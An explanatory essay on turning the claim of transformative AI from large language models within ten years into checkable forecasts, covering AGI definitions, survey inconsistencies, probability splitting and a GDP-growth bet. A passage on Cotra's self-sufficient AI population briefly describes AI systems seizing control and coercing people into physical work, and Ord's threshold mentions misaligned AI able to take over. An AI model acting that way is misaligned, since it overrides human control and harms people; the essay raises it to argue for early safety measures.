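# How to turn "transformative AI from large language models within ten years" into a forecast that can be checked

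## What the claim says and why it cannot be scored as it stands

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many researchers, executives and investors expect it within about ten years, and expect it to develop from large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others think that ten years is far too soon, that language models are the wrong starting point, or both. People usually make the claim without specifying what would have to happen for it to count as true, so neither side can be shown to be wrong. Forecasters have ways to fix this, such as definitions, dates and a named judge, but these are harder to apply to this claim than to most.

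A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It refers to an ability, whereas "transformative AI" refers to an effect. AGI has no agreed definition either, which became awkward in September 2026.

On 3 September OpenAI released a model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) quoted alongside the announcement in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Brockman did not try to show that Astra met this definition. When reporters asked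 whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on it) and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, posted that "AGI has arrived." Eleven days before his post, he had called such milestones "kind of senseless" on an earnings call (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*). According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, in March, he had cited the popularity of AI agents as evidence.

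Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reported the exchange and also criticized Marcus for helping to write one definition of AGI and then arguing from a different list of ten requirements, several of them closer to superintelligence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined Astra's results test by test. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field had no generally accepted test.

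Forecasts have the same problem as those claims about the present. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual survey, the State of AI Report, with predictions for the following year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Another is that after a month of working for customers, an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with no change to its underlying model. The second prediction is open to quibbles, but it at least involves something measurable. The closest thing to a criterion for the first is in the glossary of *State of AI Report 2025*, where Benaich (2025) conceded that AGI has no agreed definition and used the term loosely for machines that could match people.

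Even the date is unclear. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes its predictions as covering the next twelve months, and Benaich will grade them in the 2027 edition, which will probably appear before 2027 ends. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. These two well-known commentators have made opposite predictions for the same year, and at the start of 2028 both could claim to have been right.

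Benaich has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 "partials". He once predicted that the market value of ASML, a maker of chip-making machines, would reach $500 billion. It stood at about $165 billion, a clear miss. In 2018 he predicted that deep learning would go on dominating the discussion without major alternatives appearing. He graded that one "partial", acknowledging, "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." The 2018 prediction was about which technical approach would prevail, which is also much of what people argue about with language models, and even Benaich, who wrote it, had trouble grading it.

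### An event, a deadline and a route

The popular claim that transformative AI will come from large language models within ten years contains an event (transformative AI arrives), a deadline and a route (the AI must descend from language models).

Someone who says in December 2026 that large language models will lead to transformative AI "within ten years" means roughly by the end of 2036. But people tend to repeat the phrase without writing down the deadline year, so the deadline keeps moving. If the same person repeats the claim in 2030, the deadline has moved to 2040.

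The event is harder, since rival definitions could be met years or decades apart. The route is the part people most often leave out, sometimes without noticing. In spring 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go was over, and that they would go all the way to AGI. That is a bold claim about the route. In September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he put the question of whether a system is a transformer "or something else" among the "details". The two remarks are consistent, since a person can be confident about the route and also think it unimportant. But a forecast based on the spring remark could fail while one based on the September remark came true.

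### How developers build a language model

A language model is built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose central mechanism, attention, lets each part of the input draw on the others. For example, when the network processes the word "it" in a long sentence, attention can bring in information about the noun that "it" stands for.

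In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that this narrow-sounding skill is very unusual because predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He argues that a network trained on this one task therefore ends up able to do an open-ended range of things.

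Post-training then changes the weights again. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

Finally, developers surround the finished model with software that lets it search, run code, keep notes and call other programs. This can greatly improve its performance without changing the weights. Benaich cites a controlled study in which researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback available to one model, GLM-5.1, and its success rate on 100 coding tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. In the AGI Society's comparison, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

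"Today's large language models" could refer to the transformer design, the practice of pre-training on text, particular sets of weights, or the whole system, including its tools and notes. In 2036 some of these may still be in use and others not. For example, a system might still be pre-trained on text but use a different design, or it might be a transformer trained mostly on data from video and robots.

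### The clairvoyance test

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a stated deadline and stated rules for deciding the answer. Those rules, called resolution criteria, determine which observations make the answer yes, which make it no, and which make the question void. The resolver is whoever or whatever applies them, such as a person, a panel or a published data series.

To operationalise a vague claim is to replace it with one that an agreed observation can settle. The most famous attempt in this field is Alan Turing's. As Brockman recounted to Stratechery, Turing began his 1950 paper by conceding that "intelligent" has no clear meaning for a machine, and instead proposed testing whether a person in conversation can tell the machine from a human. His test is a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the one people care about. A proxy can be met and still leave the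 original question open. Brockman's interviewer remarked that AI had obviously got past Turing's test long ago, yet the two of them went on discussing what AGI is.

The standard check on a question's wording is the clairvoyance test, which comes from decision analysis. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every physical and social detail of the future, but has no special insight into what the questioner had in mind, could answer it without asking what a word means. "Will ASML's market value reach $500 billion by 1 October 2022?" nearly passes, though it leaves open whether the value counts only at the close or at any moment in the day. The claim about transformative AI fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what its terms mean before answering.

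- *"Comparable to the industrial revolution."* Comparable in what? The industrial revolution raised output, moved people off the land and took generations over it. Suppose AI doubles the growth rate of rich countries while most people keep their jobs. Or suppose it empties the offices and growth hardly moves. The clairvoyant can see either future perfectly well and still not know whether it counts.
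- *"Brings about."* Say a laboratory finishes a system in 2034 that is capable of remaking the economy, and firms and regulators need until 2045 to put it to use. If the date belongs to the system, the forecast for 2036 was right. If it belongs to the change, the forecast was wrong. Choosing the system has an odd consequence, too: some forecasters believe that existing models would transform the economy eventually even if nobody improved them further, and on that reading the event has already happened.
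- *"Within ten years."* From which day, and does "about ten" stretch to twelve? Economic statistics for 2036 will also come out in 2037, and statisticians will go on revising them after that.
- *"From large language models."* Besides the question of which part has to survive, there is the question of what sort of parentage counts. By Anthropic's internal index, which Benaich reports, its model Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Suppose a language model one day designs a successor with which it shares no component at all. In one sense the successor obviously came from language models. In another, the people who said that language models were a dead end would have a fair case for saying they had been right.

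A useful question has to pass the test, but passing is not enough. "Will the chief executive of Nvidia state in public, before 2027, that AGI has arrived?" passes easily. The answer is yes, since he has said so twice, but we learn nothing about AI from that answer. Writing questions on this subject is difficult mostly because the wordings that are easiest to judge tend to be the furthest from what people wanted to know.

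Unlike the clairvoyant, people also need a resolver, because they can agree on every word of a criterion and still disagree about whether a company's account of its own system is good enough evidence.

### Whether the vagueness does any harm

One could reply that it is too early to need a precise definition. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with a region whose borders matter only as one gets near. A traveller leaving Hamburg for the Alps doesn't need to know exactly where the Alps begin. Similarly, if someone in 2010 expected AGI in about 2060, a ten-year gap between the dates implied by two sensible definitions was modest relative to a fifty-year forecast.

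The opposing view is that the concept was never sound, and the quarrel has grown because better systems have exposed the problem. Siegler argues roughly this, saying that nobody, including OpenAI and Microsoft, could ever agree on a definition, so the word has become a marketing term.

This view has some merit, because if AGI were a real threshold and we were close to it, experts should be arguing about the last few steps, but the people Musser interviewed disagreed about what to aim for. Agüera y Arcas considers generality separate from the level of ability and thinks it came with the first large language models, as he and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel both championed AGI before companies took up the term. Bach wants a system that has read far less than a person has and reasons better, while Goertzel thinks a creative spark is missing. A machine could have any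 one of these properties without the others.

On the other hand, historians have never settled when the industrial revolution began, yet hardly anyone concludes that it didn't happen. Brockman's own account in September also seemed to describe a real change without a sharp boundary. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one, "somewhere in there", would pass most people's threshold. If Irving's picture is right, the argument should fade once systems are far better than people on all of these counts together, whereas if the concept is unsound, the argument should continue even then.

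Who is right makes little difference for a ten-year forecast. The definitions in Musser's article put the arrival of AGI anywhere from several years ago to some unknown future date, a range about as wide as the forecast period itself. Even on Irving's view, then, the border of what counts as AGI has started to matter at a distance of ten years.

### Splitting the probability

Suppose that someone has fixed the wording. There is still a reason not to ask for a single probability of the whole claim, which is that the claim is a conjunction. For it to be true, transformative AI has to arrive by the deadline and it has to descend from language models:

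P(event and route) = P(event by the deadline) × P(route, given the event)

The second factor is the conditional probability that transformative AI came from language models, given that it arrived by the end of 2036. If it doesn't arrive by then, the route question is void, because there is no system whose origins anyone could trace.

A sceptic can give the second factor as high a value as an enthusiast does, so a high value doesn't show enthusiasm for language models. A sceptic might give the event a probability of 0.05, but put the probability that it came from language models, if it did happen so soon, at 0.9 because no other approach is far enough along. The joint probability is then 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The second factor also depends on the deadline. The same sceptic might put it much lower if the deadline were 2076, because rival approaches would have had time to mature.

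Three people, Ruth, Tom and Ines, might view the claim differently. Ruth expects transformative AI by 2036 and expects it to come from language models. Tom doubts the date and has no strong view on the route. Ines is as confident as Ruth about the date but thinks transformative AI will come from another approach.

| | Event by end of 2036 | Route, given the event | Whole claim | Event by another route | No event |
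|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Ines | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Tom and Ines disagree about every part of the claim, but they give the whole claim similar probabilities, 0.10 and 0.12. Ines thinks the world will more likely than not be transformed within ten years, and Tom thinks there is a four-in-five chance that it won't. Anyone who asked only about the whole claim would consider them both sceptics, though their advice to a government or a pension fund ought to have very little in common.

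Scoring only the single number can also credit the wrong person. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2033 and owes nothing to language models, as Ines expected. Each forecast's score is the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The whole claim is false, so Tom scores 0.10² = 0.01 and Ines 0.12² = 0.0144. Tom does slightly better, even though he was badly wrong about whether transformative AI would arrive. With separate questions, Ines scores 0.16 on the event against Tom's 0.64, and 0.04 on the route against his 0.25.

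## Choosing the event to be forecast

Someone has to choose the event before asking Ruth, Tom and Ines about it separately from the route. Events that sound alike can occur decades apart, depending mostly on whether the forecast is about what a machine can do, people using it, or what happens to society afterwards.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states.

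The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electric power. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Even so, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

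### Transformative AI

Transformative AI belongs to the last stage. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the idea in 2016. The usual definition is AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition suits people who think AI will remake the world, because it matches the scale of change they expect without committing them to a view of how it will happen.

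It is also very hard to judge. When Karnofsky wrote about forecasting transformative AI on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021, a reader pointed out that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, roughly the period of the industrial revolution, but about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Software was a necessary part of the later growth, so perhaps it already qualifies. This argument seems strained, because many other things contributed to that growth. But to reject it, a resolver would need a theory of how much of the growth software caused, and economists would dispute any such theory.

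Karnofsky agreed that the term was "quite vague" and that he couldn't simply ask superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting on well-specified questions, to forecast it. He kept it because he had not seen a better way to indicate what he meant.

A panel judging whether AI has been transformative might want the kind of hindsight historians had when they settled on the name "industrial revolution", long after the first cotton mills. But a government that wanted the forecast in order to prepare would then get the verdict years after it needed to prepare. Some forecasters instead use a threshold for economic growth, which makes the event measurable but leaves out transformations that hardly show up in growth figures.

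### Abilities

In the same 2021 series, Karnofsky offered a narrower target called PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI systems that can more or less "automate all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He put the chance of something close enough to PASTA to count as transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

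PASTA describes an ability that could lead to most of the others, since automated researchers could also improve AI. But the definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be. The reader who had raised the growth figures also argued that a scientist from the past might think computers had already automated most of science. The same reader thought the last steps to full automation could take years, with growth staying near its usual pace. Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, though he didn't consider this self-evident. PASTA therefore combines an ability with a prediction about its consequences, and a question writer would do better to ask about them separately.

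A resolver could find some of the evidence in laboratories' records of who or what did the work. The word "all" makes the forecast hard to resolve, because some human activity will usually remain. But PASTA should come before its effects on the wider economy, so the forecast could still resolve early enough to give useful warning of them, unless PASTA sped up AI research so much that the warning lasted only months.

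The research group AI Impacts has used two other definitions in its surveys of AI researchers. Both appear in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of 352 researchers. High-level machine intelligence exists once machines, without human help, can do "every task" better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation, so that machines could do each whole job on their own, with better results and for less money than the people employed in it.

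In the 2023 survey, respondents to both questions were told to ignore aspects of work where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They were also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", which places both events at the capability stage.

These definitions are demanding. They include physical work, so a system that only excels at exams falls far short of meeting them. But the world could change enormously while machines were still worse than people at a few things, so either milestone may come well after the point that matters. A reader of AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey objected, more grimly, that AI could kill everyone before anybody had observed either milestone.

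Feasibility is also hard to observe, because nobody is going to build a machine for every occupation just to settle a forecast. Even the clairvoyant of the clairvoyance test would have some difficulty judging it, since knowing everything that will happen does not include knowing what engineers could have built if they had tried.

The remote-jobs question asks for the year in which AI systems will be "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", so it does not depend on robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil published their probability distributions for it in 2023. Kokotajlo at one time gave 2027 as his median, while Erdil has since given 2045 for the similar milestone of fully automating remote work.

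A remote job already reaches the employer through a screen, so an AI system could in principle take it over without a body. The question therefore covers a large part of office work, and employers could run trials of particular jobs. It misses care, construction and everything else that people have to do in person. It also leaves some details to the resolver:

- "Current" needs a date. The remote jobs of 2036 will differ from those of 2023, partly because of AI.
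- The 99% could be a share of job titles or of people employed.
- "Able to replace" is again about feasibility, and firms may keep staff for years after they could have managed without them.

A forecast about office employment could become much less useful before everyone agreed about the last few per cent. Even 99% might be too late for someone planning for a world with AI-run laboratories.

### Parity and self-sufficiency

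Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 forecast of transformative AI, has proposed two events that have little to do with the ordinary labour market. One is "parity", which she defined in a note to an August 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as the point at which the leading AI company would lose less by "firing all its human members of technical staff" than by giving up its AI agents.

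Cotra's earlier milestone was the point at which firing all the humans would slow the company by 25% or less. She expects parity to arrive at about the same time, but a company could reach one without the other. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with people and agents together, 40 with agents alone and 35 with people alone. It has reached parity, because losing the people would slow it less than losing the agents. But firing the people would still slow it by 60%, far more than the 25% the earlier milestone allows. The word "parity" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the humans no longer matter.

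Parity is useful to someone worried about AI research accelerating itself, and it could come very soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar event called the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose an all-AI research team over the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

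METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November.

No company will fire its research staff to test whether it has reached parity, so outsiders would have to rely on records, staff surveys and estimates like METR's, which put the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. The answer could also come too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about what follows parity, since they predict a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But parity could pass with little visible change outside the industry if that prediction is wrong.

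Cotra's other event would come much later in AI development. In January 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she proposed forecasting a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, could go on copying themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, etch chips and replace materials that ran out with new ones. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. By the ten-year forecast, she meant that the AI population would survive if a plague killed every human in the first quarter of 2036.

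The event depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still did the physical work at power stations, even very capable systems might fail to build the robots they needed in time. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own operations, and the raw abilities to be widely used in the industry within a couple of years of appearing. She thinks anyone who doubts this really disagrees with her about the future.

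Cotra also chose the event because it is relevant to AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But they might seize control while they still needed people for physical work, for instance by coercing people into doing it, so she warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient to put safety measures in place.

This event is vivid but nearly impossible to resolve as a forecasting question. Cotra herself expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. A decisive test would require removing all the people, which would leave nobody to observe the result. A resolver could instead inspect the supply chain for jobs that only people can do. Finding many such jobs would at least justify a confident "no".

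### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They randomly assigned people to answer about either high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labour. For each respondent, they fitted a curve to three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The table gives that year for each of the three surveys.

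| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The difference also matters for a ten-year forecast. In the 2023 results, high-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2036 was between 10% and 50%. Full automation didn't reach 10% until 2037. The same results could therefore be used to claim that AI researchers gave human-level AI a substantial chance within ten years, or a chance of less than 10%.

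The gap is odd because logic points the other way. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, including the task of fitting them together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Whenever one event guarantees another, the other must be at least as probable by any given date:

P(full automation by year *t*) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by year *t*)

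Full automation should therefore have the *earlier* median, or the same one.

Karnofsky concluded from the 2016 results that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions". He also pointed to a second inconsistency, that the median date for automating AI research was about 2104, more than forty years after the date by which other respondents expected machines to do every task, including AI research. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Careless answers should scatter, and the first inconsistency, a gap of at least sixty years, ran in the same direction in all three surveys, so something in the questions was pushing people one way.

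Grace and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the gap between the answers about high-level machine intelligence and those about labour. They note that only respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That seems unlikely to explain the gap, because researchers would have to expect a disaster that set AI back by decades, and most of those asked about labour would have to have taken it into account unprompted.

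Their other suggestion is more promising. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People more readily accept that machines will do "every task" if they haven't just been thinking about a surgeon's job. Some respondents may also have understood a task as something narrow and well specified, like folding laundry, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities that nobody has written down.

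Or the researchers surveyed may have answered about adoption despite the instruction to disregard it. Professional readers make that mistake too. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as an estimate that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Their definition of high-level machine intelligence also comes from an older survey and requires only the ability to carry out most human professions at the level of a typical person. Attaching the 2047 date to that definition would turn it into a forecast of a much easier event than the one the researchers dated.

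The exact date of 2116 deserves little weight. About half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them any date after the early 2070s is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The curve also has to reach 100% eventually, even for a respondent who thinks the event will never happen. The question format affected the answers too, though much less than the choice of event did. The 2116 result probably shows only that respondents consider the event far off, if it happens at all, but that is still a very different forecast from 2047.

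### Ord's second forecast

A looser definition might do just as well if precise ones can go this badly wrong. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord defended something like this position while arguing that people should hold "broad" timelines, which spread probability over many decades, instead of short or long ones. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

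As a rough threshold, he suggested the point at which AI had doubled the global rate of technological progress, had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over from humanity if it were misaligned.

A reader objected that these examples differ widely and that each is vague. People could argue for years over whether AI "could take over", just as they have argued over AGI, and it is unclear how to tell permanent unemployability from ordinary unemployment. If Ord wanted to base the debate on something measurable, he should choose milestones that would stay useful as the world got close to them.

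Ord conceded that his examples were vague and might not occur together, but argued that no precise definition would serve his purpose. He wanted to know the deadline for work on AI to have its effect, such as the date by which researchers needed to have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A forecaster who switched to the remote-jobs question would also have to forecast how the date of that milestone relates to the deadline for alignment. The last 1% of jobs could also delay that milestone, because people might keep them for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships that have nothing to do with the danger from AI.

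The objection is right about Ord's threshold. Suppose AI doubles the pace of technology while nearly everyone keeps a job. One of his three conditions is then met, another is not, and no one knows whether the third is, that AI "could" take over. Because the conditions are joined by "or", the threshold has been crossed, but people who had planned for mass unemployment would be unlikely to agree that the forecast had come true.

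However, it expects too much of measurable milestones. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about concrete tasks, and when she scored them in August with the help of two AI models, two had no clear answer. One was whether AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. The other was whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Every component seemed to exist, but nobody could find a documented case. These disputes are still much better than the one over AGI, because a better-worded question could have specified in advance whether the proof or the exposition counted.

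Cotra picked the tasks on her list partly because they were easy to specify, and she noticed that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that prediction markets probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions, because markets need narrow criteria. If this is right, making a milestone easier to check also tends to make it come sooner and moves it further from what people care about.

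This supports Ord's claim that there is a second forecast to make. But a vague question doesn't get rid of it. Anyone who gives a date for "the point that matters" has already combined a guess about abilities with a guess about consequences, and has merely kept the two guesses to themselves. For transformation by the end of 2036, the relation is:

P(transformation) = P(milestone) × P(transformation, given the milestone) + P(no milestone) × P(transformation, given no milestone)

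Suppose Priya gives the remote-jobs milestone a probability of 0.6, with a 0.4 chance of transformation by the deadline if it happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. Her total is 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26. Karl gives the milestone only 0.3, with a 0.8 chance of transformation if it happens and 0.03 if it doesn't, so his total is also about 0.26. They would give the same answer to Ord's question for different reasons. Priya expects capable machines but slow economic change, while Karl doubts the machines will come but expects fast economic change if they do. Checking whether the milestone was reached would show whose forecast about the machines was closer, perhaps years before anyone could judge the transformation.

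Ord's complaint about the last 1% is also easier to address than he suggests. A question writer can lower the threshold to 90%, or exclude work that the law or customers require a person to do, much as AI Impacts did with juries. Somebody then has to judge which jobs those are, but that is a smaller task than judging whether AI could take over the world.

His argument is stronger for private decisions. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving sooner, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That reasoning can help him decide whether to write even if nobody else agrees on what "transformative" means. A forecast needs an agreed definition only when other people will score it, bet on it or act on it.

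### Starting from the decision

Choosing an event starts with the decision the forecast is meant to serve. The person posing the question can write down who would act differently if the answer were yes, and how long they would need to act. A suitable event would give those people a reason to act and leave them enough time to do so. If several events would do, the easiest to check is the best choice. If that event is only a proxy, the person posing the question should also ask explicitly for a second forecast linking the proxy to the outcome of interest.

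A security agency worried about stolen or misused models needs a forecast about a capability, because a system can be dangerous before its developer releases it. An official deciding whether to slow AI research could use parity as the event, provided the companies agreed to let someone inspect the evidence. Neither event would suit a labour ministry, which needs to know about deployment and jobs.

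Sarma and colleagues suggest that policies on work and education can respond to observed economic effects, since these policy areas leave more time to watch and adjust. This works only if policy can change faster than the economy does. If a ministry needs eight years to change what schools teach and waits for unemployment to rise in 2034, it will finish in 2042. It needs an earlier event, such as employers in several industries replacing whole teams in trials, even though that is a weaker sign of what will happen to overall employment.

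If the only purpose is to settle an argument, the event should be one whose likelihood the two sides disagree about, and it has to match what they said. People who compare AI to the industrial revolution are making a claim about society, so a superhuman score or an all-AI research team would not by itself prove them right. It would still prove wrong a sceptic who had said that machines would never do such work.

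## Using economic growth as the criterion

The most common way to turn "comparable to the industrial revolution" into a number is to choose a rate of economic growth. Government statisticians already publish gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, and they settled most of their methods long before the debate about language models began. The question writer also doesn't have to guess which jobs or inventions will matter, because whoever resolves the question only has to check whether GDP grew fast enough.

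### From the industrial revolution to a threshold

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts, gives the usual argument in the background to a question about AGI and 25% growth. During the industrial revolution, annual growth in world output rose from about 0.1% to about 1%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so another tenfold increase in the growth rate would bring it to about 30%. Other forecasters use 15%, which is still far above any rate the world economy has ever reached.

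At a constant growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 20.1 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Most forecasting questions about growth require the economy to reach the threshold for only one year, and one year of 15% growth adds about as much to output as seven years at 2%.

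The tenfold argument is weaker than it looks. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) reports that British output per head grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly a fifteenfold increase. But growth in the earlier period varied so much that individual years at ten times the average were fairly common, whereas they are much rarer now. When Clancy measures the acceleration against normal year-to-year variation, an equivalent one today would raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8% a year.

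"Comparable to the industrial revolution" could mean 2.8% growth or 30%, depending on how one makes the comparison. Clancy's 2.8% would be a poor threshold for a single year, since rich countries have passed it many times. It would have to be an average over decades, and then nobody could resolve the question by 2036.

### The terms of a bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet about American economic growth agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, each staking $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total, $60,000 is staked on fast growth and $240,000 against it, so those betting on fast growth break even on average if its probability is 20%.

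MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per head rises by at least 15% within a year, by the end of 2033. "Real" means that statisticians have removed the effect of inflation. The data come from the quarterly, seasonally adjusted series that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes. If *y*(*Q*) is real GDP per head in quarter *Q*, the answer is yes if, for some *Q* up to the last quarter of 2033,

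*y*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *y* in any quarter up to *Q* − 4

Without the phrase "the highest", Moll's side could have lost to MacAskill just because the economy recovered from a slump, such as one caused by a pandemic. Suppose a recession cuts output per head from 100 to 90, and a year later output per head reaches 104. It has grown by 15.6% in a year, but it is only 4% above its previous peak, so the rebound doesn't count.

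Another clause protects MacAskill's side by counting only human beings in the population figure, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people. Otherwise, adding a few hundred million AI agents to the American population would make growth per head fall sharply even as output soared.

The remaining clauses cover revisions, since BEA publishes several estimates for each quarter as more data come in. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the third estimate for that quarter. If it shows growth above 15.5%, the bet settles immediately, regardless of later revisions. A first estimate of 15.2% followed by a third estimate of 14.8% would not count, but a first estimate of 15.8% would settle the bet even if BEA later cut it to 14%.

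Moll's side wins if no quarter has qualified by the time BEA first publishes a figure for the end of 2033, probably in early 2034, unless that figure is a close call. If BEA abandons the series, or the result is ambiguous for some other reason, a neutral arbiter decides. The bettors have not yet chosen an arbiter, so they might have to agree on one during a dispute.

### Similar tests for the whole world

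In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A similar question in the tournament was whether, by 2100, global real GDP in some year would exceed 115% of the highest figure for any full earlier year. The median probability was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts with the institute.

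This rule compares whole years, so it responds more slowly than the bet's rule. Suppose an economy grows steadily by 2% during 2032 and by 15% during 2033. Its output in the last quarter of 2033 is 15% higher than a year earlier, enough for a yes under a quarterly rule. But average output for 2033 is only about 10% above the average for 2032, because output reached its higher level only at the end of the year. A question that compares calendar years would resolve yes only if the boom continued into 2034.

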